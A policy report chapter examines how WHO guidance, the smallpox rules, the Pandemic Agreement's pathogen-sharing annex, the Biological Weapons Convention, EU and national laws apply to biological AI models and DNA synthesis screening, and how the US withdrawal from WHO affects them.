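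That support also carries a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) counts this among the main challenges for screening policy. Large suppliers could favor standards that they already meet and that a new competitor would struggle to afford. NIST's testing would help if it measured how well a screener performed without prescribing a particular method.

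Congress can't directly regulate a foreign company that sells only to foreign customers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, are not explicitly required to screen. Hopkins thinks US rules could still spread, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to adopt them.

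S. 3741 went to the Senate's commerce committee. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by mid-November 2026, when NTI urged the sponsors to merge them. NTI wants the combined bill to also cover resellers, machine makers and sales to foreign customers. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce theirs again. NTI wants a law early in the next Congress and binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year. Even on that schedule, no federal screening requirement would cover private buyers until about 2028.

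## What the World Health Organization and other international bodies can do

NIH's conditions apply only where it provides funding, and even a strict US screening law would not apply to a company that sold only to foreign customers. A worldwide standard for dual-use biology would have to come from an international body, and the World Health Organization has done the most to write one. It published the first global guidance in 2022, but no scientist, university or company has to follow it.

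### What WHO can require

WHO is governed by its member countries, which meet every year as the World Health Assembly. The assembly can adopt treaties, which bind the countries that ratify them, and regulations, which bind every member that doesn't opt out, but it rarely does either. The best-known regulations, the International Health Regulations, require countries to tell WHO about events that could become international emergencies, which could include a pathogen's escape from a laboratory. The regulations set no fines for violations, and WHO can't send a team into a country that refuses to admit it.

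WHO's general work on dual-use research is advisory, and its assessments of countries are voluntary. If a government agrees to a joint external evaluation, experts examine the country's biosafety and biosecurity as part of assessing how well it can prevent, detect and respond to health threats.

### The smallpox exception

WHO comes close to approving research in one case, smallpox. After it declared the disease eradicated in 1980, governments agreed to keep the remaining virus in only two places, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and Vector, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia. The World Health Assembly has repeatedly postponed destroying these stocks so that scientists can finish work on vaccines, treatments and tests. Under its resolutions, scientists need WHO's approval for research with the live virus, a committee of experts advises on their proposals, and WHO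 teams inspect both laboratories.

WHO has rules on smallpox DNA. No laboratory other than the two WHO-authorized smallpox repositories may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome, and scientists need WHO's permission to make fragments longer than about 500 letters. Nobody may try to assemble the whole genome. These rules are the closest thing to an international rule on synthetic DNA, and they apply regardless of who funds the work.

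The rules are limited because they depend on governments to enforce them. The United States has made unauthorized possession of the virus a serious crime, so a scientist there who broke WHO's main rule would also be breaking American law. In a country without such a law, WHO could object but could not enforce its rule.

WHO's smallpox rules are very narrow. In 2016, researchers at the University of Alberta told WHO's smallpox committee that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA bought from a supplier. A private company had funded the project. The work alarmed many biosecurity experts because it suggested that someone could recreate smallpox in the same way, but the rules didn't cover horsepox.

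The smallpox arrangement would be hard to copy for biological AI. It covers one virus, two known laboratories and material that inspectors can count. A published model can have thousands of copies in places nobody knows about, and most people use it for harmless purposes. Governments also agreed on the smallpox rules when almost nobody had a commercial reason to work with the virus, which isn't true of protein design.

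### The 2022 framework

WHO's main guidance is the 2022 *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*. WHO's earlier guidance, published in 2010, covered infectious agents and toxins, while the 2022 version covers the life sciences in general and overlapping fields, including AI. WHO staff began work on it in 2020 with three discussions among science academies, publishers and research funders. Five working groups of outside experts then contributed, and an official from NIH's Office of Science Policy took part in one of the consultation meetings.

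The framework is "not intended to be prescriptive". It starts from nine values and principles, each with a set of commitments:

- health, safety and security
- responsible stewardship of science
- integrity
- fairness
- openness, transparency, honesty and accountability
- inclusiveness and collaboration
- social justice
- intergenerational justice
- public education, engagement and empowerment

Most people would agree with all nine, but they can conflict. If the antibody laboratory from the earlier sections posted its model's weights, that would serve openness but might weaken security. WHO uses the conflict between openness and security as an example, says there is no single way to resolve it, and suggests making such decisions through an open and accountable process.

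Under the commitments, scientists should get a multidisciplinary review of whether a project's foreseeable risks are proportionate to its benefits, whether a less risky approach would be equally useful, and whether to change the research design or publication plans. WHO's general position is that scientific information should be accessible. On rare occasions, a review may conclude that wide publication would be dangerous, and the scientists may then have to omit some information and say that they have done so.

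To put the values into practice, WHO proposes six steps:

1. Identify and assess the risks and benefits.
2. Describe the values, principles and goals.
3. Work out who has a stake in the matter and what each of them should do.
4. Choose tools, such as laws, training or funding conditions.
5. Implement them.
6. Review the results and make changes.

Governments, universities and funders can all follow the same steps, and there are separate checklists for governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, civil society and private companies. A government starts by checking whether it licenses laboratories, whether it keeps an inventory of dangerous pathogens and of dual-use research, and whether its rules cover private institutions as well as public ones. Many countries would find that they lack most of these measures, and learning this may be the most useful part of the exercise.

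The framework also has seven worked scenarios, including one on DNA synthesis and one on mutational scanning, in which scientists measure the effects of many mutations. The antibody laboratory would use mutational scanning to produce training data.

### What the framework covers on AI

WHO's concept of dual-use research is broader than any in current US funding policy because it does not exempt work done only on a computer. A university that followed WHO's advice would therefore consider whether someone could misuse the antibody model, which the July 2026 US policy alone would not require.

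WHO notes that AI for drug discovery could also identify toxic molecules, a risk that Sean Ekins and his colleagues demonstrated. It warns that large collections of biological data have dual-use potential and need secure management, though scientists must be able to use them in health emergencies. WHO also discusses AI-enabled cyberattacks and the automated production of false information. These probably seemed more pressing in 2022 than models that could write genomes.

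The framework came out about two years before the first Evo model and is dated. It gives developers no specific advice about releasing trained models, including which abilities to test for, what result should cause concern, and who should decide whether to post the weights. Its general questions about proportionate risk and safer alternatives still apply, and they resemble those the Johns Hopkins researchers want reviewers to ask before anyone trains a model. But a team that already thinks its model is safe could answer them quickly.

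WHO prefers broad principles partly because lists go out of date as technology changes, an objection critics also raised against the old US policies. But two careful people can apply the same principles to the same model and reach different conclusions, and nobody has the authority to choose between them.

### Keeping the advice current

WHO calls the framework a living document and promised to begin reviewing it three to five years after publication, between September 2025 and September 2027. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have published a revised version. Meanwhile, it has tried to keep the guidance useful through advice, training and meetings.

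WHO's main source of outside expertise is a technical advisory group, which it describes in *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*. The members come from countries such as Nigeria, Egypt, Pakistan, Japan and the United States, and serve for two years in a personal capacity. One is Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had doubts about how officials would carry out the July 2026 US policy. Members can recommend priorities and identify gaps, but their conclusions are not binding, even on WHO. If WHO asks, they can also advise it on a mechanism for reporting risks. This could become important because no international system collects reports of worrying dual-use research.

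The group met five times between January 2024 and January 2025. WHO's page lists no report of a later meeting, although members helped write a set of questions and answers published in February 2026. If WHO counts the members' two-year terms from the group's first meeting, they ended around January 2026, and it isn't clear whether WHO has renewed them.

The most thorough test of the framework so far took place in Uganda from August 2023 to July 2024. The Office of the Prime Minister ran it with WHO's country office and funding from Canada. According to WHO's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* (2024), officials surveyed research organizations, held workshops for technical staff and then sought support from senior officials. They found that the country needed more awareness of dual-use research, more trained people and clearer policies. Participants in one workshop called for a comparison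 of the framework with existing Ugandan laws and an assessment of unregulated research, and they improved a draft plan for implementing the framework (WHO, 2024).

More than 50 senior figures backed the plan, and officials expected the framework to be fully operating by 2025, according to ThePrint's *Uganda commits to Responsible Life Sciences Use, receives support from 50 stakeholders*, which was based on a WHO press release. In the pilot's report, WHO's representative in Uganda more cautiously called it a first step with much still to do. WHO does not appear to have published a follow-up, so it is hard to know whether Uganda met the target.

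The pilot in Uganda showed that a government with limited resources could use the framework to start a discussion between ministries that rarely deal with the subject. It was not designed to test whether the framework prevents misuse. The people who ran the pilot also wrote its report, and nobody has compared Uganda with a similar country that did not use the framework.

WHO has also produced an online course on dual-use research for researchers, funders, publishers and policymakers. It takes about three hours, requires no previous knowledge and is available in several languages, according to *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research* by the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies.

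In its questions and answers of February 5, 2026, WHO explained how different groups could use the framework, including groups it had covered only briefly, such as military scientists who work on defenses against biological weapons. It told governments to set aside money for training and update their strategies regularly. It also promised a Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool for governments to use alongside the framework when writing laws and guidelines. The questions and answers do not mention AI.

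The publishers' meeting of September 30, 2025 dealt with AI more directly. WHO brought together representatives of major journals and a preprint publisher, and its *Governance of dual-use research* summarizes the discussion. Some journals send difficult papers to experts or more senior editors, or ask authors to declare dual-use risks. The participants named AI as one of the challenges, along with differing definitions of dual-use research and researchers who don't know that their work might qualify. They also worried about authors who use other routes to publication.

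They concluded that publishers need more consistent ways to assess papers, more expertise in new fields and better management of sensitive data and code. The last matters most for computational biology, where a journal with a policy on sensitive code could let an author publish a paper while restricting access to some files. Common rules would also make it harder for an author to take a rejected paper to a less strict journal.

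But publishers can't stop a scientist from posting a model elsewhere first. WHO would have to bring the companies that host models into the discussion, and its account of who attended doesn't mention them.

WHO set up a foresight team in 2020 to watch for new technologies that could affect health. Its 2021 exercise, *Emerging technologies and dual-use concerns*, identified 15 issues that deserved attention. The publications on WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* page include a detailed study of neurotechnology but no similar study of biological AI. WHO does not appear to have issued any guidance specifically on biological AI models in the second half of 2026, when US officials were exempting computational research and Congress was debating DNA screening.

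### The duty to share virus sequences

WHO's members are negotiating a duty to share some data about dangerous viruses, while biosecurity researchers discuss how to restrict such data. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiations, but its annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) is still being negotiated. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect.

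The annex is meant to be an exchange. A country that detects a pathogen with pandemic potential would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, it would get fair access to the vaccines, treatments and tests that companies develop from them. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Poorer countries want this guarantee because rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines.

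Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026 and still had no agreement after a two-week meeting in July. They met again in September and November. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on November 13, they said they aimed to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly.

Access to the sequences is one of the hardest issues. Developed countries want to allow anonymous access, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries fear that nobody could then tell which company had used their data, so they would be sharing it without any guarantee of vaccines in return. Negotiators also have to define "pathogen with pandemic potential" and decide which laboratories and databases will take part. Delegates at the September talks saw their positions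 converging but had not reached consensus, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, published by Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries.

The duty to share overlaps only partly with proposals to restrict pathogen data. The annex covers physical pathogens and their sequences. The strictest levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose are for functional data, so a country could share a new virus's genome within days and still restrict measurements of its mutations' effects. The sequences would fall mostly into the lowest restricted level, where the provider would let scientists use them but keep records.

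Records of who uses a database could be used to identify both companies that owe benefits and suspicious downloads. Anonymous access would make both impossible. Developing countries are asking for users to be identified so that they can get vaccines, and the resulting system could also appeal to biosecurity experts. GISAID requires its users to register and agree to conditions, which shows that scientists will accept such rules when the data are useful enough.

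Officials would still have to keep the system fast, so the annex could probably accommodate registration but not approval of each project, which takes longer. If the contracts cover commercial use, negotiators will also need to decide whether training an AI model on the sequences counts as using them, since a company might train on thousands of viral genomes and never make a vaccine from any particular one.

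A PABS database would not replace the open archives. If countries also send the same sequences to GenBank, anyone can download them there without registering. An annex designed to trace users would have to discourage countries from sending sequences to open archives, and many scientists would object.

### Treaties and other international rules

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds nearly every country. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and they must prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. The ban covers biological agents whatever their origin or method of production, so it would apply to a weapon designed with AI. It does not restrict peaceful research, even on models that others could misuse.

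The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking whether members comply. Countries exchange information about their high-security laboratories and biodefense programs and hold a review conference every five years, but no inspectors visit. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. No such system appears to be in operation. Verifying computational work would be especially hard, because a vaccine developer and a weapons program could run the same software on the same data.

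UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is also binding. It requires all countries to pass and enforce laws that keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but it lets each country decide whether those laws should cover DNA suppliers or AI developers.

Other bodies mostly offer advice. The World Organisation for Animal Health has published guidelines to help veterinary researchers identify and manage dual-use risks, which matters because many of the viruses that worry experts infect animals first. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, helps its members write biosafety and biosecurity laws and train staff. This may be as useful as any WHO guidance, since many countries have no relevant law to amend. Scientists from 20 countries contributed to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles that universities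 and academies can use in their own codes of conduct.

The European Union is the international body most likely to impose binding rules on AI developers, but its rules are poorly suited to biological models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists chemical and biological risks among these. The act exempts models built solely for scientific research. The European Commission's guidelines describe a general-purpose model mainly as one that can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ calculations to train. Evo 2 took many times more than that, but it generates DNA, so the rules for general-purpose models would probably not cover it. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would, among other things, require suppliers of synthetic DNA to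 screen orders. The European Parliament and member governments must approve it before it becomes law.

The EU also attaches conditions to its research funding, much as NIH does. Grant applicants must address the risk of misuse, and the Commission can ask a project to appoint an ethics or security adviser. These checks cover misuse of "technologies and information" as well as materials, so they could apply to a biological model before anyone trains it.

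In Britain, anyone who does genetic modification must register with the Health and Safety Executive, and some projects need its approval, regardless of who funds the work. The government's guidance on screening synthetic DNA is voluntary. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous biological abilities with the developers' cooperation, but most of its work concerns general-purpose AI.

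Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act covers private companies as well as public institutions, and WHO cites its requirement to assess dual-use risks as a model that applies regardless of who funds the research. But the act regulates people who work with pathogens and toxins, so it would have little effect on a company that only trains models.

| Instrument | Who has to follow it | What it means for a biological AI model |
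|---|---|---|
| WHO framework | Nobody | General advice that covers computational work |
| WHO smallpox rules | The two repositories, and laboratories whose governments enforce the rules | Limits on making smallpox DNA, but not on models |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Member countries | Forbids using it to develop weapons; no inspections |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose AI offered in the EU | Most biological models probably fall outside |
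| Canada's pathogen law | Anyone in Canada working with human pathogens or toxins | Little, until laboratory work begins |
| July 2026 US policy | Recipients of federal life sciences money | Free, unless a barred foreign partner takes part |

### After the US withdrawal

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO and stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had been WHO's largest funder, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

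The withdrawal may have had less effect on WHO's dual-use work than on its larger programs. Canada paid for the framework and the Uganda pilot. Americans can still join the advisory group, because members represent themselves, not their governments. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Syra Madad, who runs biological preparedness for New York City's public hospitals, are both on WHO's list. But a small team can easily lose staff or priority when an organization is making cuts, which may partly explain the long wait for the evaluation tool.

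The loss of influence is probably more serious, and it affects both the WHO and the United States. The WHO framework is due for review just as AI has made it look dated, and the United States, which funds much of the world's biomedical research, is no longer a WHO member. NIH officials won't have the formal role they had in the 2021 consultations. US rules and WHO advice had already diverged on computational work, and there is now less reason to reconcile them.

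Smallpox is an awkward case because one of the two smallpox laboratories that WHO inspects is in Atlanta, and the World Health Assembly addresses its resolutions to WHO members. The United States may well continue to accept inspections, because it wants them to continue in Russia. If it stopped, WHO could do very little, and Russia would have an excuse to do the same.

The US withdrawal also affects sequence sharing, because US companies are among the largest users of viral data and their government won't be a party to the annex. WHO could still sign contracts with individual companies, and developing countries will have even more reason to insist on them.

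The United States still influences research abroad through its funding. The July 2026 policy requires foreign laboratories that receive federal money to meet American biosafety and biosecurity standards. If two laboratories in Kampala study the same virus, one with an NIH grant and the other with money from a European foundation, the first has to satisfy NIH or lose its grant. The second follows Ugandan law and its funder's requirements, which WHO's framework can influence but can't replace.

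The conditions attached to US funding are much stronger than WHO's advice, but they apply only while the funding lasts. If the United States stops funding research in a country because it distrusts the government, it can no longer set conditions for that country's laboratories, while WHO can keep talking to them. China, for example, is likely to be on the US list of countries of concern, but a law professor from Tianjin University sits on WHO's advisory group.

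### Whether advice is enough

The best argument for nonbinding guidance is that governments will agree to it. WHO published the framework about two years after its first discussions. The Pandemic Agreement has taken more than twice as long, and countries still can't sign it. A treaty on biological AI would probably take even longer, because governments would have to agree on which models are dangerous, and the models would change in the meantime.

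Guidance also suits countries with very different institutions. The American system relies on universities having a biosafety committee, a compliance office and lawyers who understand federal grants, and even US biosafety staff struggled with the 2024 policy. A country without these could not copy the July 2026 policy, but it could give a dual-use role to an existing research ethics committee, as WHO suggests. WHO also thinks that only a small share of the world's life scientists know about dual-use issues and can manage them. A legal duty to report worrying research won't achieve much if scientists don't recognize such research.

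In *Building Trust Through Transparency in Biorisk Management*, Madad and Lentzos (2024), who belonged to WHO's advisory group but were writing for themselves, make a different case, based on trust. They argue that scientists should be open about the purpose, possible benefits and possible harms of risky research, and that countries should share their failures as well as their successes. People may be more willing to be this open with an adviser than with an agency that can end their funding. Under the July 2026 policy, for example, a scientist who is late to report an unexpected result has reason not to report it at all.

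Transparency has limits in this field, though, because a full public account of why a model is dangerous could help someone misuse it. Madad and Lentzos write that research should be done "as openly as possible", which allows for exceptions but does not specify who decides on them.

The main objection to soft guidance is that only people who are already careful follow it. The Evo 2 developers, who took precautions voluntarily, would probably have read WHO's advice too, but a developer who never thinks about misuse won't look for it. WHO's own analysis supports this objection. WHO writes that a lack of national laws and official policies makes it harder to raise awareness and give scientists a reason to act, and that bottom-up efforts need support from those in authority.

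Voluntary guidance has also been slow in practice, despite its head start. More than four years after the framework came out, WHO has one completed national pilot, a short course, and a tool that was still unreleased in February 2026. In roughly the same period, AI models went from predicting the shapes of proteins to writing working virus genomes. A government that would rather not legislate can also point to a voluntary framework instead.

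Supporters can reply that WHO never meant the framework to work alone, and that a foundation could write part of it into a grant now. But the current version has plenty of language about values and very little that a funder could copy into a contract for building a biological model. WHO could use the review it has promised by September 2027 to add a short set of questions for developers to answer before they publish a model's weights, and to say what kind of answer should stop a release.
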